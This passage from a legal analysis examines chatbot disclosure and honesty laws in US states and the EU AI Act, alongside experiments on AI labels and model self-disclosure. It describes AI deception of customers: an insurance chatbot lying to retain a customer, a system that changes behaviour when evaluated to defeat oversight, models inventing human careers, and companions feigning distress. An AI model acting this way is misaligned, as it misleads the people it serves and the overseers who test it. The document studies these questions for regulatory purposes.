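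| New York | Outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" | Withhold the feature unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor |

Proving a breach in Washington requires showing the purpose of the praise, and in California it requires comparing the praise with what the child did to earn it. New York's wording requires neither. Popular AI notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, and that the final text dropped this condition without defining flattery. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be encouragement or flattery. New York's law covers features that produce flattery "at any point" in a conversation, so a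 single remark might be enough for a breach.

What New York's law prohibits depends on what "sycophancy" means. AI researchers use the word for telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or honesty. Suppose a chatbot tells two pupils that their proofs are excellent, but only one proof is sound. In the researchers' sense, only the praise for the faulty proof is sycophantic, and one has to check the proofs to know that. If a New York court instead treats sycophancy as another word for flattery, the accurate praise could be unlawful too.

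Other items on New York's list could make a chatbot less candid. One covers output framed as the companion's "personal opinions", even when the user asked for an opinion, so a pupil who asks which of two essays is better might get an evasive answer. Another item restricts the use of personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. In another example that Brinsa takes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The rule might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her.

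The Business Council opposed an earlier version of the law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would affect the educational and general-purpose tools that minors use every day. The trade group Tech:NYC raised free-speech objections to the final law.

### Who enforces these laws

SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue. Regulators and plaintiffs may still try to use California's unfair competition law, as Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains. SB 243 lets users harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025).

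Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A child would struggle to show this if a chatbot had only flattered them too much. SB 1119 also requires independent audits of operators' child-safety measures, the first by 2029, although companies with revenue below $500 million have until 2032.

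In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Individuals can sue in both Washington and Oregon, but LexBlog notes that only Oregon's bill provided for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss. New York's S9051B makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, restitution for users and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

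Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's law, and the April version of the bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's office was still revising the rules in October 2026. In its covering letter to the October draft, the office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them.

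Federal law could still displace some of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute on its own, and this one excluded child-safety laws from the legislation it proposed. That legislation would therefore be less likely to override rules protecting minors than rules protecting adults, such as Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human to any user.

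### How close the bans come to an honesty duty

When a legislature bans chatbots from claiming to be human or licensed, it already knows that a chatbot is neither, whatever the conversation. An inspector therefore needs only the transcript and, in states that require reasonable measures, the operator's record of what it did to prevent the claim. The bans still resemble small honesty duties, because such a claim would usually be a lie.

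The bans apply regardless of what the chatbot believes. An operator in Washington that told its companion chatbot it was Anna from Lyon would be in breach, as an EU provider would, because that instruction could not count as a reasonable measure. In this respect the bans are accuracy rules, each covering only whether the chatbot is human.

This makes them easy to enforce but hard to extend. A legislature could add more facts to the list, but it couldn't write down what every home insurance policy covers. To cover the flood question, it would have to impose a general duty of accuracy or honesty, and someone would then have to examine the policy or the chatbot's input in every disputed case.

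The rules on flattery have less to do with honesty, because praise can be sincere and deserved, and a chatbot can lie without flattering anyone. California's rule comes closest to an honesty requirement, because judging whether praise is disproportionate means checking it against what the child did, though this covers only the accuracy of compliments.

### The flood question in three states

Most companion laws would not cover the insurance chatbot. SB 243, for example, excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. SB 1001, which is about sales and makes disclosure a complete defence, is a better test of the first group.

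Suppose that a chatbot on a website counts as an automated online account. The mistaken answer does not breach SB 1001, because nobody meant to deceive the customer. The insurer is not liable under SB 1001 for the lie either, because the banner told her that she was talking to an AI. The lie does look like the conduct that the law describes, since it concerned the content of the communication and served to keep her from buying elsewhere. But even without the banner, she would have to show that the insurer used the chatbot with the intent to mislead her about what it was, and the chatbot's own reasons for lying would not prove that.

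Washington exempts customer-service bots unless they sustain a relationship with the user and produce output likely to stir emotions. An insurer could lose the exemption by giving its chatbot a memory and a warm manner, so that it asked returning customers about their pets, for example. The ban on claiming to be human would then apply, but neither the mistaken answer nor the lie contains such a claim. If the chatbot had said "I'm a person, and yes, your policy covers floods", it would have broken the ban by saying it was a person, even if the policy did cover floods.

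New York's S9051B exempts a customer-service chatbot only if it can't respond on other topics. Many chatbots built on general language models will help with a recipe if asked, and if this one does, the insurer loses the exemption. The customer by the river is an adult, but that may not matter because the insurer never checked her age, and an operator can provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that a user isn't a minor.

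The mistaken answer should pass because it contains no praise. The lie doesn't contain any either, so it also passes if sycophancy means only flattery. By the researchers' definition, though, the lie was sycophantic, because the chatbot told the customer what she hoped to hear, against its own information, so that she would stay. A court might well hesitate to apply a law about unsafe companions to an answer about flood cover. If the court did apply it, the attorney general would need evidence of why the chatbot answered as it did, and S9051B sets out no way to get that evidence.

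## Checking whether labels protect people from false statements

Disclosure rules mostly leave readers to deal with a chatbot's false answers. The best defence of these rules is that people who know they are dealing with an AI will trust it only as much as an AI deserves, and will check what matters to them. The European Commission makes this argument when it writes that notices help people calibrate their trust. Researchers have run enough experiments to test it.

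### The case for relying on labels

People often can't recognise an AI without help. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI text and speech have lost the oddities that used to give them away, and that companies now build AI into phone lines and messaging services where users expect a person. Someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI may share private information, take advice too readily or fall for a fraud.

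Knowing the source of a statement is also useful in itself. Shoppers discount what a salesman says about his own product, even if they can't tell which of his sentences are false. A label lets people treat chatbots with similar caution without a regulator having to decide what is true, so it works even for questions no regulator could answer. Labels might also help people learn where chatbots tend to go wrong, because a customer who knows which answers came from chatbots can notice patterns in their mistakes over the years.

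The label can protect the customer by the river only if she notices it, trusts the chatbot less as a result, and doubts its false answers more than its true ones. Suppose that 100 customers each read one true and one false statement about their policy (the numbers are invented).

| | Believe the true statement | Believe the false statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 40 | 30 |
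| Label that lowers all belief equally | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Label that helps people tell them apart | 70 | 25 | 45 |

The label in the second row stops ten customers from believing a false statement but makes ten others reject a true one, so customers as a group are no better at telling the two apart. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. If five answers in a hundred are false, a customer who becomes ten points more sceptical of every answer will reject nineteen additional true answers for every additional false one. That could still be worthwhile if doubting a true answer only means making a phone call, while believing a false one means losing her house. But this kind of label works by making her more sceptical in general, which she could have been without it.

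### Noticing a label without being moved by it

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

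The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by 0.11 points between messages with the AI label and messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

This result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured people. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so participants who changed their minds were not persuaded by false statements. The experiment shows that messages can stay persuasive when labeled, but it did not test how a label affects belief in false statements.

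In a newer experiment with live conversations, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot about one of 60 policies. The chats took place in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. The researchers told the bot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat, which they couldn't dismiss for ten seconds, and a permanent banner during it. Both said that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same card with the bot's actual instructions added, and a banner warning that the bot was there to change their opinion.

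Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference below 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger one. Of the participants shown the notice, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But it gave them little new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a notice, said they had been talking to an AI. In the group without a notice, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

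In the third group, attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. People who had read the instructions silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. So a notice can weaken a chatbot's influence if it contains something people don't already know, in this case what the bot was instructed to do.

An insurer could in principle display "This chatbot is instructed to stop you from leaving", but that would help only if someone had given the instruction. In the case of the lie, the chatbot may have developed that aim without being instructed to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that such a notice depends on what the company chooses to report. They measured how far participants' views shifted, not whether participants became better at spotting false claims. Since the bot was supposed to argue from evidence, some of the claims the warned group resisted may have been true.

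Other studies do find that people are more suspicious of an AI, but this suspicion can also weaken messages meant to correct false beliefs. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical misinformation, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. The review also describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

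Across many experiments such differences tend to cancel out. Huang and Wang combined 121 of them, with 53,977 participants, and found that AI and human communicators were equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

### Trusting the source a little less

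Labels on news have a clearer effect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, so their result is easier to generalise than one from volunteers on a survey site. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of its range, but did not significantly change support for the policy.

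A defender of disclosure can fairly count this measurable loss of trust as a success against overtrust. But every participant read about the same proposal, with no false version for comparison, so the result can't show whether the doubt was justified.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) did include false headlines. It reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. This result is close to the second row of the invented table. Labeling false headlines "false" lowered the ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times as much.

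The second experiment investigated the reason. Participants were sceptical if they got no explanation of the label, or if they read that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. They were not sceptical if they read that the AI had only improved the style, or had written a first draft. The sceptical participants' doubts were about how the article was produced, which is what an origin label describes, and not about whether the headline was right.

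Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who makes it. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how people regard someone who admits to using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

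These figures measure trust in a person or firm, not belief in a statement, so they are weak evidence of whether a reader would catch an error. They are relevant to compliance, because the professor who grades carefully with AI and admits it loses trust, while a careless colleague who keeps quiet loses none unless someone finds out. The researchers write in an account for the University of Arizona that people who are found out lose even more trust than those who disclose. That deters only people who expect to be caught. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, raises a similar worry about posts, because some research finds that labelled posts attract less engagement.

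### Telling true claims from false ones

The most direct test comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Each post had a claim and a picture, and every combination of true or false claim with human-made or AI picture appeared equally often. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a correct label on every AI picture. In a third group, a third of the posts had the wrong labelling.

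Labels on AI pictures increased how often people correctly rejected false claims shown with them, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures. Belief in true claims with human-made pictures did not clearly change.

To combine these effects, the researchers used a standard measure of how well people separate true from false:

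d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that she accepts, and the function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. In the invented table, d′ is 0.78 in the first and second rows and 1.20 in the third. In the experiment, d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups that saw them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it would be rash to conclude that labels make people worse judges, but there is no sign that they made people better ones.

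Participants seem to have taken an "AI-generated" label as a hint of "false" and a missing label as a hint of "true". They did this in the group with wrong labels too, so an AI picture without a label gained credibility. Even so, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

The gain for unlabelled falsehoods resembles the "implied truth effect" that earlier researchers found with fact-checking labels. When some false stories carry a warning, people assume that the rest have passed a check. Researchers have not settled whether AI labels generally have this effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi did not find it with headlines, and suggest that pictures may work differently. Article 50 requires no label on AI-written articles that an editor has reviewed, so if the effect is real, readers might be more likely to believe any mistakes the editor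 missed.

Even a specific and correct warning may not stop a deepfake video from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced people who said they believed the warning, although Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this.

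A vaguer warning protects people less. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% identified just the deepfake, while nearly half also marked a genuine video as fake. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves users in a similar position, because it doesn't identify which statements are wrong.

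### Asking a chatbot what it is

All these experiments assume the label is correct. A banner is part of the website, so it is correct whatever the model does. But when a customer asks the chatbot whether it is a person, as the EU and Washington rules anticipate, the model usually writes the answer.

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of that question to six models from 2025 or earlier. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user arrives. With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models said they were AIs almost every time. When the prompt gave them a simple character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most did so less than 50% of the time. When the prompt also told them never to admit to being an AI, no model disclosed that it was one in more than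 1.5% of text answers. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked raised the rate, but not above 25%.

Giving a chatbot a name and a personality, like Jane's, is an ordinary commercial choice. A company might do it to make the chatbot friendlier, without any wish to deceive, and switch off the disclosure as a result.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when prompted to play an expert. Sixteen models with publicly available weights answered four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. None asked outright whether the model was an AI. Across 19,200 responses, the share in which the model acknowledged being an AI varied greatly with the role in the prompt.

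| Role given to the model | Responses acknowledging that it is an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

When asked the first question, models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in 3.8% of responses, and those playing a financial adviser did so in 35.4%. Some models described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations. These percentages are averages. Individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% across the four professional roles, and a model's size was a poor predictor of how it would behave.

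The profession itself may not explain the differences, because Diep used only one wording per role, and the neurosurgeon's prompt included 25 years of experience at top medical centres. The study didn't cover closed models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. An AI judge sorted the responses and agreed with Diep's own labels on 94.9% of the 177 used for comparison.

A model that recounts its years in surgery may or may not be lying. The same models nearly always acknowledged being AIs when given no role, so the information was available to them. But a prompt that says "You are a neurosurgeon" can look like an invitation to play a part, and lines in a play aren't assertions. Diep calls the invented careers "credential fabrication" without attributing any intent to deceive. Still, a patient who earnestly asks where the advice comes from hasn't agreed to role-play.

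A second experiment kept the neurosurgeon role and changed one line of the prompt. The general instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. The more specific "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, though a third of the responses still gave no sign that an AI was speaking. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered disclosure to 12.4%.

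An insurer could therefore display a correct banner above a chatbot called Martin that claims to have worked in claims for twenty years. To answer customers' questions about Martin truthfully, the insurer needs either a model that is honest about itself or a way to bypass the model. Among the possible remedies, Gausen and colleagues list filters that detect questions about identity and make sure the reply discloses the AI. Users can sometimes trick such filters, but the approach is feasible because the right answer never changes.

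### Impersonation and long-term use

Labels help most when people would otherwise be wrong about who is speaking. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message, and only 31% thought an AI had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label correctly identified the author as an AI. That correction may be all the protection someone needs when deciding whether to confide in a supposed counsellor or whether an online admirer exists.

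A label works only if whoever runs the AI obeys the law. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom won't add one, and Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that the victims of such calls may never think to ask whether the caller is an AI. A model that reliably disclosed that it was an AI would at least make the crime harder to commit.

Labels on text sometimes make people slightly more doubtful of what they read, whether it is true or false. In a chat where people already know they are talking to an AI, a further notice seems to do little to reduce overtrust.

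The experiments measured reactions within a single session, so it is unknown how those reactions change over months or years. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their notice about the bot's aims might become less effective as people get used to it. The limited evidence on ordinary labels is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the loss of perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, so the loss may shrink as the technology becomes familiar. But Reimann told the University of Arizona that trust also fell among people who used AI frequently.

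The calibration defence also assumes that people will check answers and learn from the ones that turn out wrong. These experiments recorded beliefs, attitudes and intentions, usually minutes after the label appeared. A better test would give customers a chatbot with a known error rate for several months, show reminders to only half of them, and count how often each group opened the policy before relying on an answer.

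## Deciding whether the EU ban on deceptive techniques covers a model's false statements

Customers who see a label must still work out which of a chatbot's answers are false. But the AI Act also has a ban concerning manipulation and deception, Article 5(1)(a), that could apply to the answers themselves. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

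Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market an AI system, put it into service or use it if all of the following are true:

1. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. It does so with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
3. The distortion comes from "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
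4. As a result, they take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
5. This "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or to someone else.

The ban applies to providers and deployers, so both the software company and the insurer could be liable for what the insurance chatbot says. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is again the lower of the two. A software company with a turnover of €8 million could therefore be fined up to €560,000, compared with €240,000 for a missing banner. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give these high fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. These guidelines, like those on Article 50, are not binding.

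### The five elements in order

Any one of the three kinds of technique satisfies the first element. Subliminal techniques work without people being aware of them, for example through images that flash past too quickly to notice. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim to" steer people in a way that undermines their free choice. They often exploit a bias or a weakness. Deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy.

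This definition of deceptive techniques is the closest thing in Article 5 to a rule about false statements. It applies whether or not the system had information that contradicted its statement, so as worded it could cover even an honest mistake if the mistake deceived people.

For the second element, the European Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour. It draws on EU consumer law, which considers how an average consumer would react. But where manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may look at its effect on a particular individual. That could matter in many chatbot cases, because a chatbot writes each answer for one reader.

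An informed decision, the third element, requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. A customer who wrongly believes that her policy covers floods doesn't know the main risk of keeping it. The chatbot may still try to persuade her to stay, for example by truthfully telling her that the insurer pays claims faster than its competitor. This gives her relevant information and leaves the choice to her.

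The fourth element seems to require that people actually take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission, again following consumer law, considers it enough that the technique is likely to have this effect, or capable of having it. A company could challenge that interpretation in court, because Article 5(1)(a) uses "reasonably likely" only about harm.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and a plausible causal link must run from the technique through the decision to the harm. This last element excludes the most cases.

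### False information that nobody planned

According to Recital 29, which explains the ban, the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of if they "can still be deceived" (European Commission, *Recital 29*). A banner saying that the chatbot is an AI is therefore not a complete defence under the EU ban, although disclosure is one under California's SB 1001. In its guidelines, the Commission treats visible disclosure as reducing the risk of deception, but accepts that people may sometimes be deceived despite a notice.

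The Commission also writes that the ban may cover systems that deceive people without any human intending it, because a system can learn to deceive if that improves its performance. Suppose the software company trained the insurance chatbot by rewarding it whenever a customer renewed a policy. If false reassurance led to more renewals, training would reinforce false reassurance, even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

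The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Such a system can mislead its testers without stating anything false. The Commission considers this behaviour especially dangerous because it defeats human oversight.

Hallucinations get more lenient treatment. A system that "incidentally presents false or misleading information and hallucinates" may not count as using deceptive techniques, given the current limits of the technology. This is especially so if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely. The Commission's examples of such contexts are health, education and elections. Insurance is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive,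 and the Commission treats insurance as a risky context under Article 50.

In a footnote, the European Commission defines hallucination as the generation of fabricated or incorrect information that the developers didn't intend. Both the chatbot's lie about flood cover and the mistaken answer fit this definition, since the developers intended neither. The distinction between them therefore depends on the word "incidentally". The falsehood was incidental if the chatbot misread a clause while trying to answer, but not if it gave a false answer because false answers keep customers, since the falsehood then served a purpose.

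### Whether a technique needs a purpose

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how the law treats hallucination, reads the ban more narrowly than the Commission does. It argues that the word "purposefully" implies "an expectation of absolute proof of manipulative purpose". On this reading, the ban does not cover a model that misleads people merely because it is fluent and seems trustworthy. The paper regards this as a serious gap in the Act.

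Much in the Act supports a narrow reading. The phrase "deploy a technique" suggests using a method, and someone who once gives a stranger wrong directions has not used one. If every false statement with a bad effect counted as a technique, the first element would add almost nothing to the other four.

Recital 29 also supports this side. It says that a provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm, but it does not say the same about an intention to distort behaviour. It says that it may not be possible to assume such an intention where the distortion results from outside factors that the provider or deployer could not foresee or control. It would be odd to include this qualification if the intention to distort behaviour were irrelevant.

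The phrase "or the effect" is a problem for the narrow reading. If a system can breach the ban through its effect on behaviour, nobody should have to prove that someone wanted that effect. Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that the technique must be purposeful but the distortion need not be. For example, a shop might deliberately add a countdown timer to speed up purchases, and the timer might impair customers' judgment without the shop wanting it to.

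This reply is weaker for deception, because it is unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive". The European Commission lists "purposefully manipulative techniques" and "deceptive techniques" separately, and Recital 29 refers to "manipulative or deceptive techniques" without the adverb. *Beyond Accuracy* also describes the ban too narrowly, as limited to manipulation that is intentional and subliminal, when subliminal techniques are only one of the three kinds of technique the ban covers.

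*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a position between the two while the Act was still a draft. It would have defined deception as an intentional act by the AI system itself, so a purpose was necessary but no human had to have it. The final Act contains no such definition, but the European Commission comes close to this idea when it writes that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system.

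The proposed definition covers only false impressions about the AI's own "goals, capabilities, operations, or effects". A lie about an insurance policy, as in the flood question, would probably fall outside it, unless one argued that the chatbot was also hiding its goal of keeping the customer.

Lawmakers could have settled the dispute when they amended Article 5 in July 2026, but they left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. Providers breach them if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

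Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that lawmakers know how to cover unplanned output when they want to, and supporters of the broad reading can answer that the words "or the effect" already cover it. Neither argument is decisive, but reproducibility would be a sensible test of whether a falsehood is a technique. Giving the same false reassurance whenever a customer mentions a competitor seems to qualify, while a single unexplained error in ten thousand conversations does not.

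The best reading of the text is probably that the ban can apply even if no human planned the deception, but that an isolated false statement is not enough. Only the Court of Justice can confirm this.

### The flood question under Article 5

Suppose the customer by the river renews her policy because of what the chatbot told her, when she would otherwise have bought flood cover elsewhere. The river then floods her house, and she has to pay for the repairs herself. Her decision was badly informed and her loss is large, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the chatbot used a prohibited technique.

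The mistaken answer probably doesn't breach the ban. The chatbot misread a clause, and the European Commission would treat that as incidental if the software company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable precautions. The insurer's position would be weaker if the chatbot had misread the clause for every customer since the spring and the insurer had ignored their complaints. Even then, the insurer could argue that a persistent fault is not a technique.

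The case against the lie is stronger. The chatbot presented false information to keep the customer, and on the Commission's reading it doesn't matter that no human intended this. The authority would still have to show that this was more than a single odd answer. It could run the chatbot through several hundred test conversations that differed only in whether the customer mentioned a cheaper quote. If the chatbot gave false answers about floods much more often when the customer mentioned the quote, that would be good evidence of a technique, even without access to the chatbot's reasoning.

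A true but misleading statement also falls within the European Commission's definition, which covers "false or misleading information". The Commission notes that under the Court of Justice's consumer case law, accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The chatbot did much the same when a customer asked about the river and it talked about burst pipes and fast payments. So on the Commission's reading, accurate output can breach the ban, contrary to what *Beyond Accuracy* concludes.

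The misleading truth would be the hardest of the three to prove, because each sentence is something a helpful chatbot might say and the software company could call the answer clumsy rather than deceptive. Test conversations would again help, especially if the chatbot mentioned the exclusion to customers who had already renewed but not to those still deciding.

The false report could also fall under the ban, because the person harmed need not be the person the system deceived. If the claims manager relies on the report and rejects a valid claim, the customer loses the money.

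### How much harm is enough

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Serious injuries and the destruction of property count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. The same lie about flood cover can therefore have different legal results depending on the harm involved.

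| What happens after the lie | Is the fifth element present? |
|---|---|
| The customer reads the policy the next day and buys flood cover elsewhere | No, if one looks only at her case, since she has lost an evening |
| Water ruins €400 worth of garden furniture | Probably not, unless she can hardly afford the loss |
| Water ruins the ground floor, and repairs cost €60,000 | Probably yes |
| The repairs cost €60,000, but no insurer would have offered her flood cover | Probably not, because she would have had no cover anyway |

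The chatbot's lie caused the customer's lack of cover, though the insurer might object that the river caused the damage. Under Recital 29, outside factors can matter if the company could neither foresee nor control them, but an insurer can hardly call a flood unforeseeable when the customer has just asked about one.

The insurer could also breach the ban without any flood happening, because the harm only has to be reasonably likely. If each house has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, a court might not consider harm to one customer likely. But if the chatbot has deceived 5,000 such customers along many rivers, about 50 of them will have an uninsured flood in an average year. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could reasonably assess the likelihood of harm across all 5,000.

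The ban probably doesn't apply if each person's loss is trivial, even when many people are affected. Suppose the chatbot lies to 100,000 customers about a €5 fee, and together they lose €500,000. The European Commission considers scale relevant, but it also writes that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm.

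### A companion that feigns distress

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot at eleven in the evening that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it is frightened of being alone and begs him to stay, so he talks to it until midnight. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a marketing study of how real companion apps respond when users say goodbye, identifies six manipulative tactics, including emotional dependency and fear of missing out. Users stayed longer than they had intended because of psychological pressure rather than enjoyment. The study compares these tactics to the manipulative techniques in the AI Act.

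It is hard to say whether the chatbot's plea is dishonest, because that depends on how the model represents its own state, if it does so at all. An authority could avoid this question by treating the plea as a manipulative technique, since it exploits the user's sympathy whether or not the chatbot is frightened. If the company designed the farewells to lengthen conversations, they would satisfy even the narrow reading. If the chatbot learned them in training, the European Commission would still apply the ban, unless the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

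The plea also changed what the user did, since he would otherwise have gone to bed. But an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm. The European Commission says the ban does not cover a companion whose humanlike design makes it more engaging, as long as it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Its example of a harmful companion app is one that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

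Most cases will fall between these examples. Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, so an authority could consider a year of such evenings as a whole. If the user now sleeps four hours a night, has lost his job and no longer sees his friends, the harm is probably significant. The authority would still have to show that the chatbot's farewells contributed to it, and the company would probably argue that he was lonely before he installed the app.

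*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* suggests that the more intense and negative tactics are likely to provoke a backlash, whereas subtle ones, such as fear of missing out, may keep people talking without their noticing. Complaints to an authority would therefore tend to miss the subtle tactics.

The case is easier to make when the user is a child, because Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority still has to show significant harm, but it doesn't have to show that the chatbot impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission writes that loneliness alone does not count as a specific social or economic situation, so a case about a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

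In an earlier case, the harm was clear, but whether a chatbot caused it was open to dispute. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a Belgian man who, according to reports from March 2023, died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate and falsely told him that his wife and children were dead. His widow said he would still be alive without these conversations.

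The ban did not yet exist, but if it had, the company could have argued that his illness was an outside factor, and the authority could have replied that he had described his despair to the chatbot for weeks. *Manipulation and the AI Act* also argues that a label doesn't necessarily protect people from emotional manipulation, because they can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

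### Enforcement up to December 2026

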